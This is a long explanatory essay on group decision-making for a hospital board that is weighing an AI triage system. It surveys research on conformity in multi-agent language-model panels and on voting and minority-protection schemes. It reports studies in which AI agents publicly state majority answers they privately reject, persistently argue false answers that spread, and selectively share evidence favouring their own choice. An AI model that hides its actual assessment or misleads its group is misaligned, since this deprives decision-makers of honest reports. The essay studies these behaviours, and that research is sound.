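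In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a panel of five AI agents has to choose the job candidate with more positive findings. All five read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also has three private notes, two for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. Each agent therefore sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, and picks the wrong one. If the agents share all their notes, the count is 11 to 8 for the stronger candidate.

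If the members voted before discussion, they would all choose the wrong answer, even though the group already has the facts it needs. In other cases, correlated errors often come from a limitation that all panel members share. Groups of people often fail these tasks too, because they rely on what everybody already knows and look for support for their first preference.

### The critical withholding rate

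Mansuri and colleagues also worked out when discussion can rescue a group whose majority is wrong. In their mathematical model, each agent has a private answer and a public one, and sees only the others' public answers. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees can do one of two things:

- With probability c, it states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately with probability a.
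- Otherwise it states its own answer. It may then reconsider, and the more disagreement it sees, the more likely this is.

The net correction rate g is the rate at which agents move to the right answer by reconsidering, minus the rate at which they move away from it. If agents always reconsider when everyone they see disagrees with them, and then choose correctly 80% of the time, g is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

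Now take a group in which almost everyone is wrong. In each round the few correct members lose supporters at the rate ca, because some of them conform and then adopt the majority's answer. They gain supporters at the rate (1 − c)g, because only those who speak up can persuade anyone. The correct minority grows if the gains exceed the losses, which happens when c is below

c* = g / (g + a)

With g = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical rate is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If members withhold 40% of the time, the minority gains at a rate of 0.36 and loses at 0.20, so it grows. If they withhold 70% of the time, it gains at 0.18 and loses at 0.35, so it dies out.

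If members never came to believe what they said to please the group (a = 0), the critical rate would be 1, and even a few honest statements would eventually lead the group to the right answer. If they always came to believe it (a = 1), the critical rate would be 0.375. The formula has no positive solution if reconsidering does more harm than good. It also assumes that only a very small minority is correct at the start, and a group that starts with enough correct members can reach the right answer even above the critical rate.

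### Telling agents to be honest, or to get along

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models with three sets of instructions. In the first, they told agents to give their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone, because a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. In the second, they told agents that the team valued agreement, that contradicting the group was harmful and that they would be judged partly on cohesion. The third set didn't mention agreement or dissent. Agents sided with the majority least when told to be honest and most when told the team valued agreement. The further a group's rate of siding with the majority was above that group's critical rate, the less the group gained from discussion compared with voting at the start.

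To test whether withholding was a cause, the researchers replaced some agents' public answers. When they made every agent state the majority's view, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When they published the private answers instead, only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, gained more. The other three had been giving the same answer in public and in private, so they had no hidden dissent to reveal.

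All six models tested this way gained more from discussion when researchers switched off their step-by-step reasoning before answering (or, for one model, only turned it down). The change had no consistent effect on withholding. With reasoning on, agents were at least as likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, and they corrected mistakes less often. Reasoning models also tended to share the notes that supported their own choice and keep back the ones that pointed to the right answer. GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, although it was the weaker model.

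This does not justify a hospital switching off reasoning in general, because the gain compares a group only with its own first vote, and the task fixed how many agents could be right at the start. On a hard diagnosis, reasoning may improve the first vote by more than it reduces the gain from discussion.

The estimates of c count some persuasion as withholding, because the researchers counted an agent as withholding whenever it stated the majority's view after privately disagreeing in the previous round, even if new evidence had changed its mind in between. The pattern also held on two of three other benchmarks, one of them medical, but was unclear on the third. Groups with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicted, mainly when agents shared their private notes. Sharing facts seems to help in a way that the model does not capture, because it counts only opinions.

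### What AI agents say in public and in private

Other experiments have found large gaps between agents' public and private answers, in both directions. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) had 20 agents discuss a rule such as a compulsory return to the office. The instructions gave 16 of them private reasons to oppose the rule, but also told them that they wanted to fit in and were in the minority. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these opponents did not oppose the rule in public. Without the remarks about fitting in and being in the minority, the range was still 52% to 92%.

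An agent then openly objected and asked whether it was the only one. This led to a clear rise in opposition in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. One ally made far more difference to Asch's volunteers, although they were judging lines rather than office rules. YS's study also counted neutral statements as conforming, so some of these agents may have been hedging.

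Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the opposite gap. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while one or three of them kept arguing for the same false answer. The share of ordinary agents who ended up giving that answer in private was 0.6% when no agent argued for it, 44.8% when one did and 60.5% when three did. In the groups with three, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%, so anyone reading the discussion would have greatly underestimated how far the false answer had spread.

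Agents that still gave the right answer in private were poor at defending it. They rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns. In the rest, they hedged, ignored it or occasionally endorsed it. Knowing more facts didn't stop agents from abandoning them. Two models each knew 85% of the facts in one dataset before the discussion, but one abandoned 25% of those facts and the other 80%.

These two studies have different implications for the hospital. A private vote after discussion would reveal the opposition that YS's agents kept to themselves, but in Huang and colleagues' groups most of the votes would be for the false answer.

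### Traces of the abandoned answer

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked an AI agent questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, the agent must first identify the country as Spain. The agent answered Madrid, then answered again after three scripted agents said Rome. Ni and Zou used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is ready to produce, and checked whether "Spain" was still among the top 100.

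In three of four models, agents that switched to the majority's answer still carried a trace of the original country or city, which appeared in the top 100 more often than an unrelated place did. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in a Gemma model. In a Llama model it was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the agent could no longer see its first answer.

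The researchers don't take these traces as proof that the agent still believed its first answer, because a model can work out "Spain" again from the question while answering "Rome". Artificially strengthening the trace brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases in one Qwen model and 19% in the other, but had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Counting these traces would not improve a vote either. When copies of a model debated freely, the most common stated answer after one round was at least as accurate as the most common internal one.

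An agent's private answers are also weak evidence of what it believes, because they are responses to another prompt, and changing the prompt can change the answer. A nurse who tells a friend something they wouldn't say at the board, by contrast, reveals an opinion they had reason to hide. When Huang and colleagues asked agents for their own view instead of one based on their knowledge and the discussion, the share giving the false answer fell from 58.8% to 53.1% overall and from 69.8% to 54.8% for one model. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiment, asking for both answers in one reply instead of two changed the estimate of how often agents adopted the majority's view. YS's agents had private opinions only because their instructions supplied them.

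A hospital can still use private answers without calling them beliefs. It needs to know whether they differ from the public answers, and which set is right more often.

### Correct minorities that lose

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) checked 14,400 runs of AI teams on medical questions. In 5.11% of them, one or more agents in the minority had the right answer, but the team kept the majority's wrong answer. In one case, a radiology agent noticed that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but two other agents thought the spaces looked normal, and the team sided with those two.

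The rate was under 4% when teams first combined their views, but 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. Longer discussion may not have caused the rise, since the cases that went to further rounds were probably harder. The discussions added little, as agents repeated their first views in 98.42% of cases instead of going back to the patient's data. The agent that summed up trusted a specialist's title without checking the evidence in 35% of first summaries and 69% of third ones. An AI auditor made these judgements, and in a test against medical experts it raised far more false alarms than it missed problems, so the true rates may be lower.

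He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models from different developers debate 1,754 general questions. The models split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. Always siding with the minority would therefore be a bad policy, but so would ignoring it when mistakes are serious. Given how the hospital weighs the two mistakes, it should keep a patient in if the chance that discharge is wrong exceeds 1 in 21. If lone dissenters among its reviewers were right as often as they were among these models, a single objection would be enough to keep the patient in.

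He and colleagues trained a small statistical program to decide when to overturn the majority. It used 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter held the same position throughout and offered new arguments. The most useful feature was how much support each side's reasoning had received from the other agents. The program overturned 48 decisions, 39 of them correctly, which raised overall accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the same debates and ruled on them, it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, so the group would have done better keeping the majority's decisions.

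The program's gain is small and probably slightly overstated, since the researchers used results from each dataset to set how readily it would intervene on that same dataset. The program also needs past disagreements with known answers. A hospital could use such a program to flag split decisions for a physician to review, without letting it reverse any.

### People facing several AI systems

Experiments with robots in place of Asch's assistants have given mixed results. One found no significant conformity and another found significant conformity, according to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), while in a third, children went along with the robots and adults tended to resist.

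People follow AI advice more often when it comes with reasons. For *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people online to predict whether a stranger earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. Each person answered, read the advice of one, three or five AI systems, and answered again. Every system was right 70% of the time. The table shows what people did when they disagreed with most of a three-system panel.

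| Prediction | Kept a correct answer, panel unanimous | Kept a correct answer, panel split | Switched to the correct answer, panel unanimous | Switched to the correct answer, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting AI system made people much more likely to stick to a correct answer, as an ally did in Asch's experiments, but also less likely to accept a correction. When people had disagreed with the panel's majority, their final answers were no more accurate with a split panel than with a unanimous one. The questions on which the systems split may also have been harder.

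Accuracy was three or four percentage points higher with three AI systems than with one on two of the three tasks, but five systems did no better than one. When five systems split three to two, their advice didn't help. The hospital has little reason to show its board more than three AI opinions.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared human and AI pressure on moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some of their 165 participants heard six other people on a video call give answers that most people would reject. Others heard a recording, presented as a single AI system, give the same answers with or without a short justification. The AI answers swayed participants about as much as the human group did when they included a justification, but much less when they didn't.

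Participants also wrote down their answers privately. Spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time among those facing the human group, but only 2.6% of the time among those who heard the AI system give reasons. People apparently went along with the group to avoid standing out, but were persuaded by the AI system. A secret ballot would therefore remove much of the human group's influence but almost none of the AI system's.

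### First votes, ballots and speaking order

The board should collect a first vote before members hear each other's views, because a ballot held after discussion comes too late to undo persuasion. The first views due on day 5 of the timetable serve this purpose, but the form should also have space for each bloc to list what it knows that the others may not. In a hidden-profile task everyone's first vote can be wrong, so a form with only a yes-or-no choice could record agreement on the wrong answer and miss the facts that could correct it. It might also make people feel obliged to defend their first position.

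AI reviewers should also vote first, but whether they should see that vote again depends on the model. Ni and Zou measured how often agents gave in to three others when they could see their own first answer and when it was hidden.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
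| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

Seeing the earlier answer made three of the models less likely to give in and the fourth more likely. All four are small, so the hospital would have to run this test on its own reviewers.

Speaking up may also help members keep their own view. Among agents in Huang and colleagues' groups that held the right answer, 2.3% of those that publicly corrected the false claim had switched by the end of the round, compared with 39.7% of those that endorsed it. This doesn't prove that endorsing the claim changed an agent's answer, because the agents that endorsed it may already have been wavering. But it fits the model above, in which members who say something to go along with the group later adopt it as their own view.

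**Anonymous ballots.** Anonymity is hard to arrange on the hospital board because the two weakest blocs, the nurses and the patients, are the only ones whose votes can always be worked out from the total. Each large bloc has 4 votes, the nurses have 2 and the patients have 1, so anyone who hears the total against a motion can divide it by 4 and look at the remainder. A remainder of 1 means that the patients voted no, 2 means the nurses did, and 3 means both did.

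For first votes, the secretary should therefore count each bloc once and circulate the objections without names. Members will still be able to tell that an objection about night shifts came from the nurses. The final vote can stay sealed until the count, but it should then become public because the 900 nurses need to know how their delegate voted.

Huang and colleagues shuffled the speaking order in every round. Some agents started a round with the right answer and then endorsed the false one. Of these, 45.5% had switched privately by the end if all three persistent agents spoke before them, compared with 24.0% if none did. An agent's chance of switching also rose with the number of ordinary agents already won over, from 9% with none to 66% with five or more.

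On the board, the patients and nurses should speak before the three large blocs, and the AI panel should speak last. Releasing all the human blocs' written views together, so that nobody has to answer after a majority has formed, would be simpler still.

### Devil's advocates

If nobody objects, a group can appoint a devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared people who sincerely disagreed with people who played that role. Sincere dissent stimulated better thinking than any of the three versions of the role they tested. An assigned advocate objects to every motion, so the objection is not evidence against any particular one. Colleagues may also feel that they have dealt with the other side simply because they listened to the advocate.

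Real disagreement seems to help even when the dissenter is wrong. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave groups of three a hidden-profile hiring task. Groups whose members began with different preferences found the best candidate more often than groups that began in agreement, even if nobody had preferred that candidate at first. Disagreement gave them a reason to keep exchanging information. The hospital could apply this by having the chair ask each bloc for its private facts before going on whenever the first votes are unanimous, because nobody will have had a reason to mention them.

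An AI system can play devil's advocate without the social risk a colleague would face, as one already does for the director who has it argue against every acquisition. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) tried this with groups deciding whether to follow an AI model's recommendation. Having a language model argue against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

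An AI advocate that never stops arguing is hard to tell apart from the persistent agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where one such agent was enough to win over almost half of the others. Reasons from an AI system also changed people's private answers, and a devil's advocate will often give reasons for something false. The hospital's advocate should therefore have no vote, be clearly labelled, and make its case only once, after the human blocs have submitted their first views, with evidence that the board can check. The AI reviewers need a different instruction, closer to Mansuri and colleagues' honest one. They should object when the evidence supports an objection, whatever the others have said, and otherwise report that they found none.

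## Protecting a minority in the count and after it

Even if the nurses say everything they know and the other blocs listen, a motion can pass by 13 votes to 2. The board can protect the nurses further by changing how it counts votes or by giving them rights that take effect after the count.

### Double majorities

A double majority requires a proposal to win two counts made on different bases. In the Council of the European Union, most proposals need the votes of 55% of the member states (15 of 27), and those states must contain at least 65% of the Union's population. The first count stops a few populous countries from outvoting the rest, and the second stops many small ones from doing so. States with more than 35% of the population can block a proposal, but only if at least four of them oppose it. Without that condition, Germany, France and Italy, which together have nearly half the population,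 could block any of these proposals by themselves.

The second count helps only if it measures something new. Suppose the hospital board passed motions with 8 of its 15 votes but also required the support of three of its five blocs. This would be equivalent to requiring 9 votes, and the three large blocs could still pass anything without the nurses or the patients. A second count among the people most exposed to the decision would give more protection. If a motion needed 8 votes and the support of either the nurses or the patients, the large blocs would have to win over at least one of them.

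This means the majority must make concessions or see some of its motions fail. It will also seek the support of whichever bloc wants fewer concessions. Management could offer the nurses a better rota and get the discharges approved while the patients still object. Requiring the support of both blocs would prevent that, but would give each of them a veto.

### Votes that members can save or concentrate

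A double majority counts a bloc that dreads a motion the same as one that mildly dislikes it. Two other systems let members put more votes on the motions they care about most. With storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed, each member gets one vote per motion and can save it for a later one. With quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, each member gets a budget of credits, and casting v votes on a motion uses v² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and five use 25. In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank bills that needed funding.

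The cost rises with the square of the number of votes so that each extra vote costs more than the last, in proportion to the number already bought. A member who weighs that cost against the value of winning will therefore buy about twice as many votes on a motion that matters twice as much to them.

Say five wards will vote on five motions this year, and one motion would send every discharged patient's night-time calls to ward E. The other four wards mildly favour it. Each ward has either five storable votes or 25 credits, and can buy fractions of a vote.

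| Method | Votes for (wards A–D) | Votes against (ward E) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 4 | 1 | Passes |
| Storable votes, E uses all five | 4 | 5 | Fails |
| Quadratic, A–D spread credits evenly | 8.9 | 5 | Passes |
| Quadratic, A–D spend 1 credit each | 4 | 5 | Fails |

If ward E puts everything on one motion, it multiplies its influence there by five with storable votes, but only by √5 (about 2.2) with quadratic voting. In both cases it has nothing left for the other four motions, which compensates the majority.

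Whoever controls the agenda can exploit this. A motion to close ward E's staff room would make ward E spend votes defending the room, even if nobody intended to pass the motion. Free credits also show only how a ward ranks the motions against each other. A ward that all five motions would harm gets no more credits than one that hardly cares about any of them.

Quadratic voting is also very sensitive to false identities. Ward E gets 5 votes for its 25 credits, but it would get 25 votes if it could split them among 25 invented voters. Splitting storable votes gains nothing unless each new identity brings new votes. Real voters can get a similar bonus by agreeing to support each other's motions. If five wards each care about a different motion and spend all 25 credits on their own, each motion gets 5 votes. If they agree to spend 5 credits each on all five motions, each motion gets 11.2. Allowing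 one budget per accountable person would stop copied AI systems from multiplying votes, but it would not stop AI proxies for different people from coordinating.

### A slate instead of a single winner

When a group can choose several things at once, a minority needs only its share of the choices rather than an outright win. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, applied this idea to written opinions. They asked 100 US residents about abortion policy and used a language model to condense the answers into five statements.

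With 100 people and five statements, each statement has to represent 20 people. The procedure looks for a statement that some group of 20 would all rate as highly as possible, assigns those 20 to it and sets them aside. It then does the same for the 80 who remain, and so on. The language model writes the statements and predicts how each person would rate them. If its predictions were perfect, the procedure would guarantee that no group of 20 would all rate another statement above some level while all rating their assigned statements below it.

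Fish and colleagues then showed the statements to a new sample of 100 people, matching 20 people to each statement. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below the middle of the scale. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), allows statements of different lengths. It warns that without a further condition, a slate could give a rare opinion as much space as a common one.

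A slate describes opinions but can't be used to decide whether the hospital should allow the discharges, because its statements may contradict each other. The board could still use one to choose the five objections that management must answer. The majority would give up a few places on the list. A group of fewer than 20 in 100 would have no guaranteed place, so people would again have a reason to create false identities.

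### Polis and agreement across groups

Another approach looks for proposals that opposed groups both accept. On Polis, an online consultation tool, people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software sorts the participants into groups that vote alike, and scores each statement by what the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines as the product, over all groups, of

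(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a group that hasn't voted yet a value of one half. Here is how 100 hospital staff might vote if Polis found a group of 70 and a group of 30.

| Statement | Group A agrees (of 70) | Group B agrees (of 30) | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the discharges on every ward | 66 | 3 | 69 | 0.12 |
| Start on one ward for three months | 42 | 21 | 63 | 0.41 |
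| Wait for another hospital's results | 33 | 15 | 48 | 0.24 |

The most popular statement ranks last, below even a statement that most voters rejected, because hardly anyone in group B accepts it. The formula is therefore more useful for finding a starting point for negotiation than for making the final decision. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used the formula to choose the principles for Anthropic's model, after Polis had divided the participants into two groups.

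A simpler score is the lowest level of agreement in any group. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used this score to test whether statements get agreement from both sides by being vague, and found no sign of this in data from Polis. But people wrote those statements to express their views, and a proposer who knew that the score decided the outcome might write differently.

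### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for agreement between opponents without dividing them into groups. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, give the model that decides which notes everyone sees:

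predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how lenient rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n is. The numbers f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on a line that the software infers from past ratings and that turns out to resemble left and right in politics. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and raises the predicted rating. Partisan support therefore goes into f_n, and only the support that partisanship can't explain goes into i_n. X displays a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

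To see the effect, take equally lenient raters at positions +1 and −1, with μ = 0.3. Ninety raters on one side call a note helpful, and ten on the other side call it unhelpful. Its 90% approval would have satisfied the rule that X used before, which required 84%. To reproduce these ratings, however, the model needs i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5, so the note stays hidden. If 80% of each side found another note helpful, it would have i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0. X would display it, although it would have failed the old rule. (The real software also pulls all these numbers towards zero, i_n more strongly than f_n, so a note needs a good many ratings to qualify.)

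Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter (now X), surveyed users to compare the two rules. People who saw notes chosen by the new model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the figure was 22%. But the researchers also used this survey to pick the new model from several candidates, and in a later survey the model's figure was 26%, so the first comparison probably overstated its effect.

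The new rule may also have changed how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after the switch in February 2022. Contributors divided less neatly into two camps (a measure of this division fell from 0.740 to 0.649), but the negative share of their interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators preferred the later notes, though in a sample of 160 the difference could easily have been chance. Other things on the platform also changed in those months, and the study can't separate their effects.

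Protecting the minority this way means fewer posts get a displayed note. Bertani and colleagues cite research in which only about 13% of posts with a proposed note got a displayed one, after an average of 26 hours, when most of the sharing was over. Opponents can also get a displayed note removed later. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran the selection without raters of opposing views, and the estimated helpfulness of notes that had disappeared rose more than that of notes that had stayed up. The study does not establish whether those raters were removing bad notes or campaigning against good ones.

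### AI writes, people rate

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes but not rate them. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025. An AI writer must first pass quality checks on its 50 latest notes, and its daily limit on submissions then depends on how people have rated its earlier notes.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a single AI writer, built by the team that runs Community Notes, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had received no notes from humans and 30% had received none from AI.

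Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer. Over three months it submitted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On the scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, at least partly because the AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

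An AI writer trained on ratings learns what people on both sides will accept, which isn't quite the same as learning what is true. Miller and colleagues' writer also deletes its notes when it predicts that they will fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings, so a few early raters can decide a question meant for a broad group. The hospital could still copy the division of labour and have an AI system draft compromise wordings for the triage motion, provided that the people affected do the voting and somebody checks the facts separately.

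### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system for drafting compromise statements and described it in *Science* in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement, the members criticise that statement, and the language model revises it.

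Across the experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, by 56% to 44% in the main comparison, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together after the process, and the results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population. An analysis of the wording found that successful statements included the dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position.

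The count gives dissenters little protection. The system combines rankings by the Schulze method, under which a statement that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote always wins. In a group of five, three members who share a first choice can decide the winner. Dissenters have to influence the result through the round of criticism, which works only if the model takes their criticism into account.

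In 2025 Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, including several of the machine's developers, showed that they could train language models to stand in for individual participants in this kind of process. Predicting public opinion is harder. *Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, used simulated survey respondents to search for rewordings of a policy that would raise agreement and narrow the gap between groups. Agreement rose in the simulation, but the simulated respondents matched real opinion poorly from the start. A reworded proposal received 58.1% agreement in a real survey, but the survey did not include the original wording, so the rewording may have made no difference.

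A shared statement works better than a slate for a hospital that has to act, but the patients' delegate should be able to refuse to sign it. Otherwise outsiders will assume the delegate consented to it.

### Small groups that no large cluster resembles

These rules protect a minority only if the software puts it in a group of its own. In the Polis example, 28 people in group A rejected the one-ward trial. Suppose ten of them are the night staff of that ward, who would rather start on every ward because that would spread the extra calls. They vote like the rest of group A on everything else, so the software leaves them there, where they have almost no influence, and the trial scores 0.41. If the software made them a third group, the trial would score 0.04, below the 0.11 for starting on every ward.

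Polis forms opinion groups with k-means, a simple, old method, and chooses the number of groups automatically. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that no single method is right and that k-means can find only some kinds of pattern.

A group can also lose out because its members aren't moderate enough. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a website with three red users and three blue ones that highlights the three comments with the best support across colours. All three appeal to the same two moderates, one of each colour. The other two reds agree on a comment, and so do the other two blues, but neither comment is highlighted. Revel and colleagues add a condition called justified representation. When k comments are chosen for n users, any group of at least n/k users who approve of the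 same comment must include someone who approves of a chosen one. Here n/k is two, so at least one user in each pair would approve of a highlighted comment. In their test on real comments about campus protests, adding the condition represented many more people without lowering the measured quality of the conversation.

The best evidence from a working system suggests that the problem is less serious than the objection implies. The objection is that Community Notes places everyone on one line, so it might miss disagreements that run in another direction. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding this line improved the model's predictions of ratings it hadn't seen, while a third line hardly helped. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided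 left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that leaned furthest to one end of it.

The two-line model also gave these notes low helpfulness scores and wouldn't have published them either, so the one-line model didn't change the outcome, though it may look like silencing. The one-line model does lose the information that a definite group found the notes helpful, because it records them simply as less popular. Whether X should publish such notes is a separate choice, and requiring agreement across both divides would make publication even harder.

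Too few ratings can also silence people. X published 7.8% of Community Notes written in Greek, compared with 10.9% of notes overall. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure was 11.7%. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the model wrongly hid about 1% of helpful notes when every rater rated every note, but more than 40% in larger simulated datasets.

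Community Notes also puts pressure on dissenters through its rule on who may write notes. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to rate enough notes in line with their final verdicts before they may write their own. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the smaller side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Long-standing raters shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that people adapted to the rule. But Twitter changed owners that October, so the rule may not fully explain these changes.

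The hospital can avoid some of this because it knows its staff. It should list the small groups that a decision would affect, such as the night staff, and publish each group's votes separately, regardless of which clusters the software finds. It should never make a member's future influence depend on whether they agreed with the result.

### Minority reports and review dates

After losing a vote, members can at least put their reasons on record in a minority report, a written dissent that the group publishes with its decision. Committees of the US House of Representatives, for example, print dissenting members' views in their reports.

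The majority should have to answer a minority report in writing within, say, ten working days, because a report that nobody has to read protects very little. Replying takes a few hours, as long as the dissenters can't submit hundreds of pages. An empty reply is a more likely abuse, and the board could reduce that risk by asking both sides for a prediction. If the physicians write that early discharge will double the rate of missed sepsis in patients over 75, and management writes that it won't, the hospital can later check who was right.

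Dissent can also be useful after the vote to people who weren't there. Ahmed, Toliver and Nakib (2025), in *Majoritarianism and Monoculture (M&M)*, criticize blockchains for discarding it. A program running on a blockchain receives only the version of events that won, so it can't pause when many of the computers disagree. The hospital could attach the physicians' warning to every discharge the triage AI recommends for a patient over 75, so the doctor on duty would see it.

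A fixed review date requires the board to reconsider its decision without the minority having to ask. Six of the board's 15 votes can already stop the discharges, but the nurses and the patients have only three between them and may struggle to get the question back on the agenda themselves.

The review date should depend on how many discharges the hospital needs to tell whether the AI is worse than its doctors. Suppose doctors miss sepsis in 1% of the elderly patients they send home, and the physicians fear that the AI will miss it in 2%. After 200 discharges, the doctors would be expected to miss two cases and the AI four, but an AI no worse than the doctors would still miss four or more about 14% of the time by chance. After 1,000 discharges, the expected numbers are 10 and 20, and such an AI would miss 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. A majority that wanted an easy renewal would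 therefore have reason to hold the review after 200 discharges, when a higher miss rate is harder to detect.

Review dates create uncertainty for supporters, since nobody wants to retrain staff for a system that may stop in six months. Frequent reviews also let opponents reopen the same dispute repeatedly. A fair compromise is one review after an agreed number of discharges, with the data chosen in advance.

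### Rights that grow with size, and appeals

Company law gives minority shareholders more rights as their holdings grow. In England and Wales, as Ahmed and colleagues describe, holders of 5% of the shares can circulate a resolution and require a general meeting, holders of 10% can demand an audit, and holders of about a quarter can block the most important decisions. On the hospital board, the patients have 6.7% of the votes and the nurses 13.3%. Under the same thresholds, either group could call a meeting and the nurses could also order an independent audit of the triage AI, but only the large blocs could stop a decision. An audit right suits a group that suspects a factual mistake, because it produces evidence without stopping the decision. A group could abuse this right by ordering repeated audits, so it might have to pay for a second audit if the first found nothing.

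An appeal lets someone outside the majority review the decision. It works best against breaches of procedure, such as closing the hearing early, because an outsider can check those without redoing the board's work. If the appeal body can also reconsider whether the discharges are a good idea, it becomes a second board, and the two sides will fight over who appoints it instead.

An appeal, like a safety objection before the vote, should delay discharge only for the patients it concerns. The reviewer should be able to reject a groundless appeal within a few days.

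### Leaving with one's share

Some DAOs let dissenters withdraw their money and leave. MolochDAO, which has funded work on the Ethereum blockchain since 2019, introduced a version called "ragequit". A successful proposal takes effect only after a waiting period, during which members who didn't vote for it can give up their shares and withdraw a proportional part of the treasury. In Lido's system, by contrast, depositors leave by withdrawing their own ether.

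Suppose a group has a treasury of $1 million and 100 shares, and a majority votes to give $400,000 to a project the minority considers worthless. A member with 10 shares can leave with $100,000. If she stays and the project is worthless, her shares will be worth $60,000. Even a majority trying to steal the whole treasury could take only the money of the members who stayed.

The members who stay pay for the whole project. If the holders of 40 shares leave, they take $400,000, the project takes another $400,000, and the remaining 60 shares are worth about $3,300 each instead of the $6,000 they would be worth if everyone stayed. Every departure therefore gives the others more reason to leave, as in a bank run. The right to leave also attracts people who buy in only to use it. In September 2023 the holders of more than half the tokens in Nouns, another DAO, left with about $27 million, and some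 of them had bought in for less than their share of the treasury was worth.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, dissenters on a blockchain can only leave or set up a rival system. Patients can't leave a hospital as easily, but they could have the right to refuse a discharge by the triage AI and ask for a doctor. If 5% of patients used this right, the doctors could probably cope. If half did, most of the saving would disappear, and the board would learn how many patients wanted a doctor to decide, which no vote had shown. Staff might then press patients not to ask, so the hospital should offer everyone the choice in writing.

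### Whether the losers accept the result

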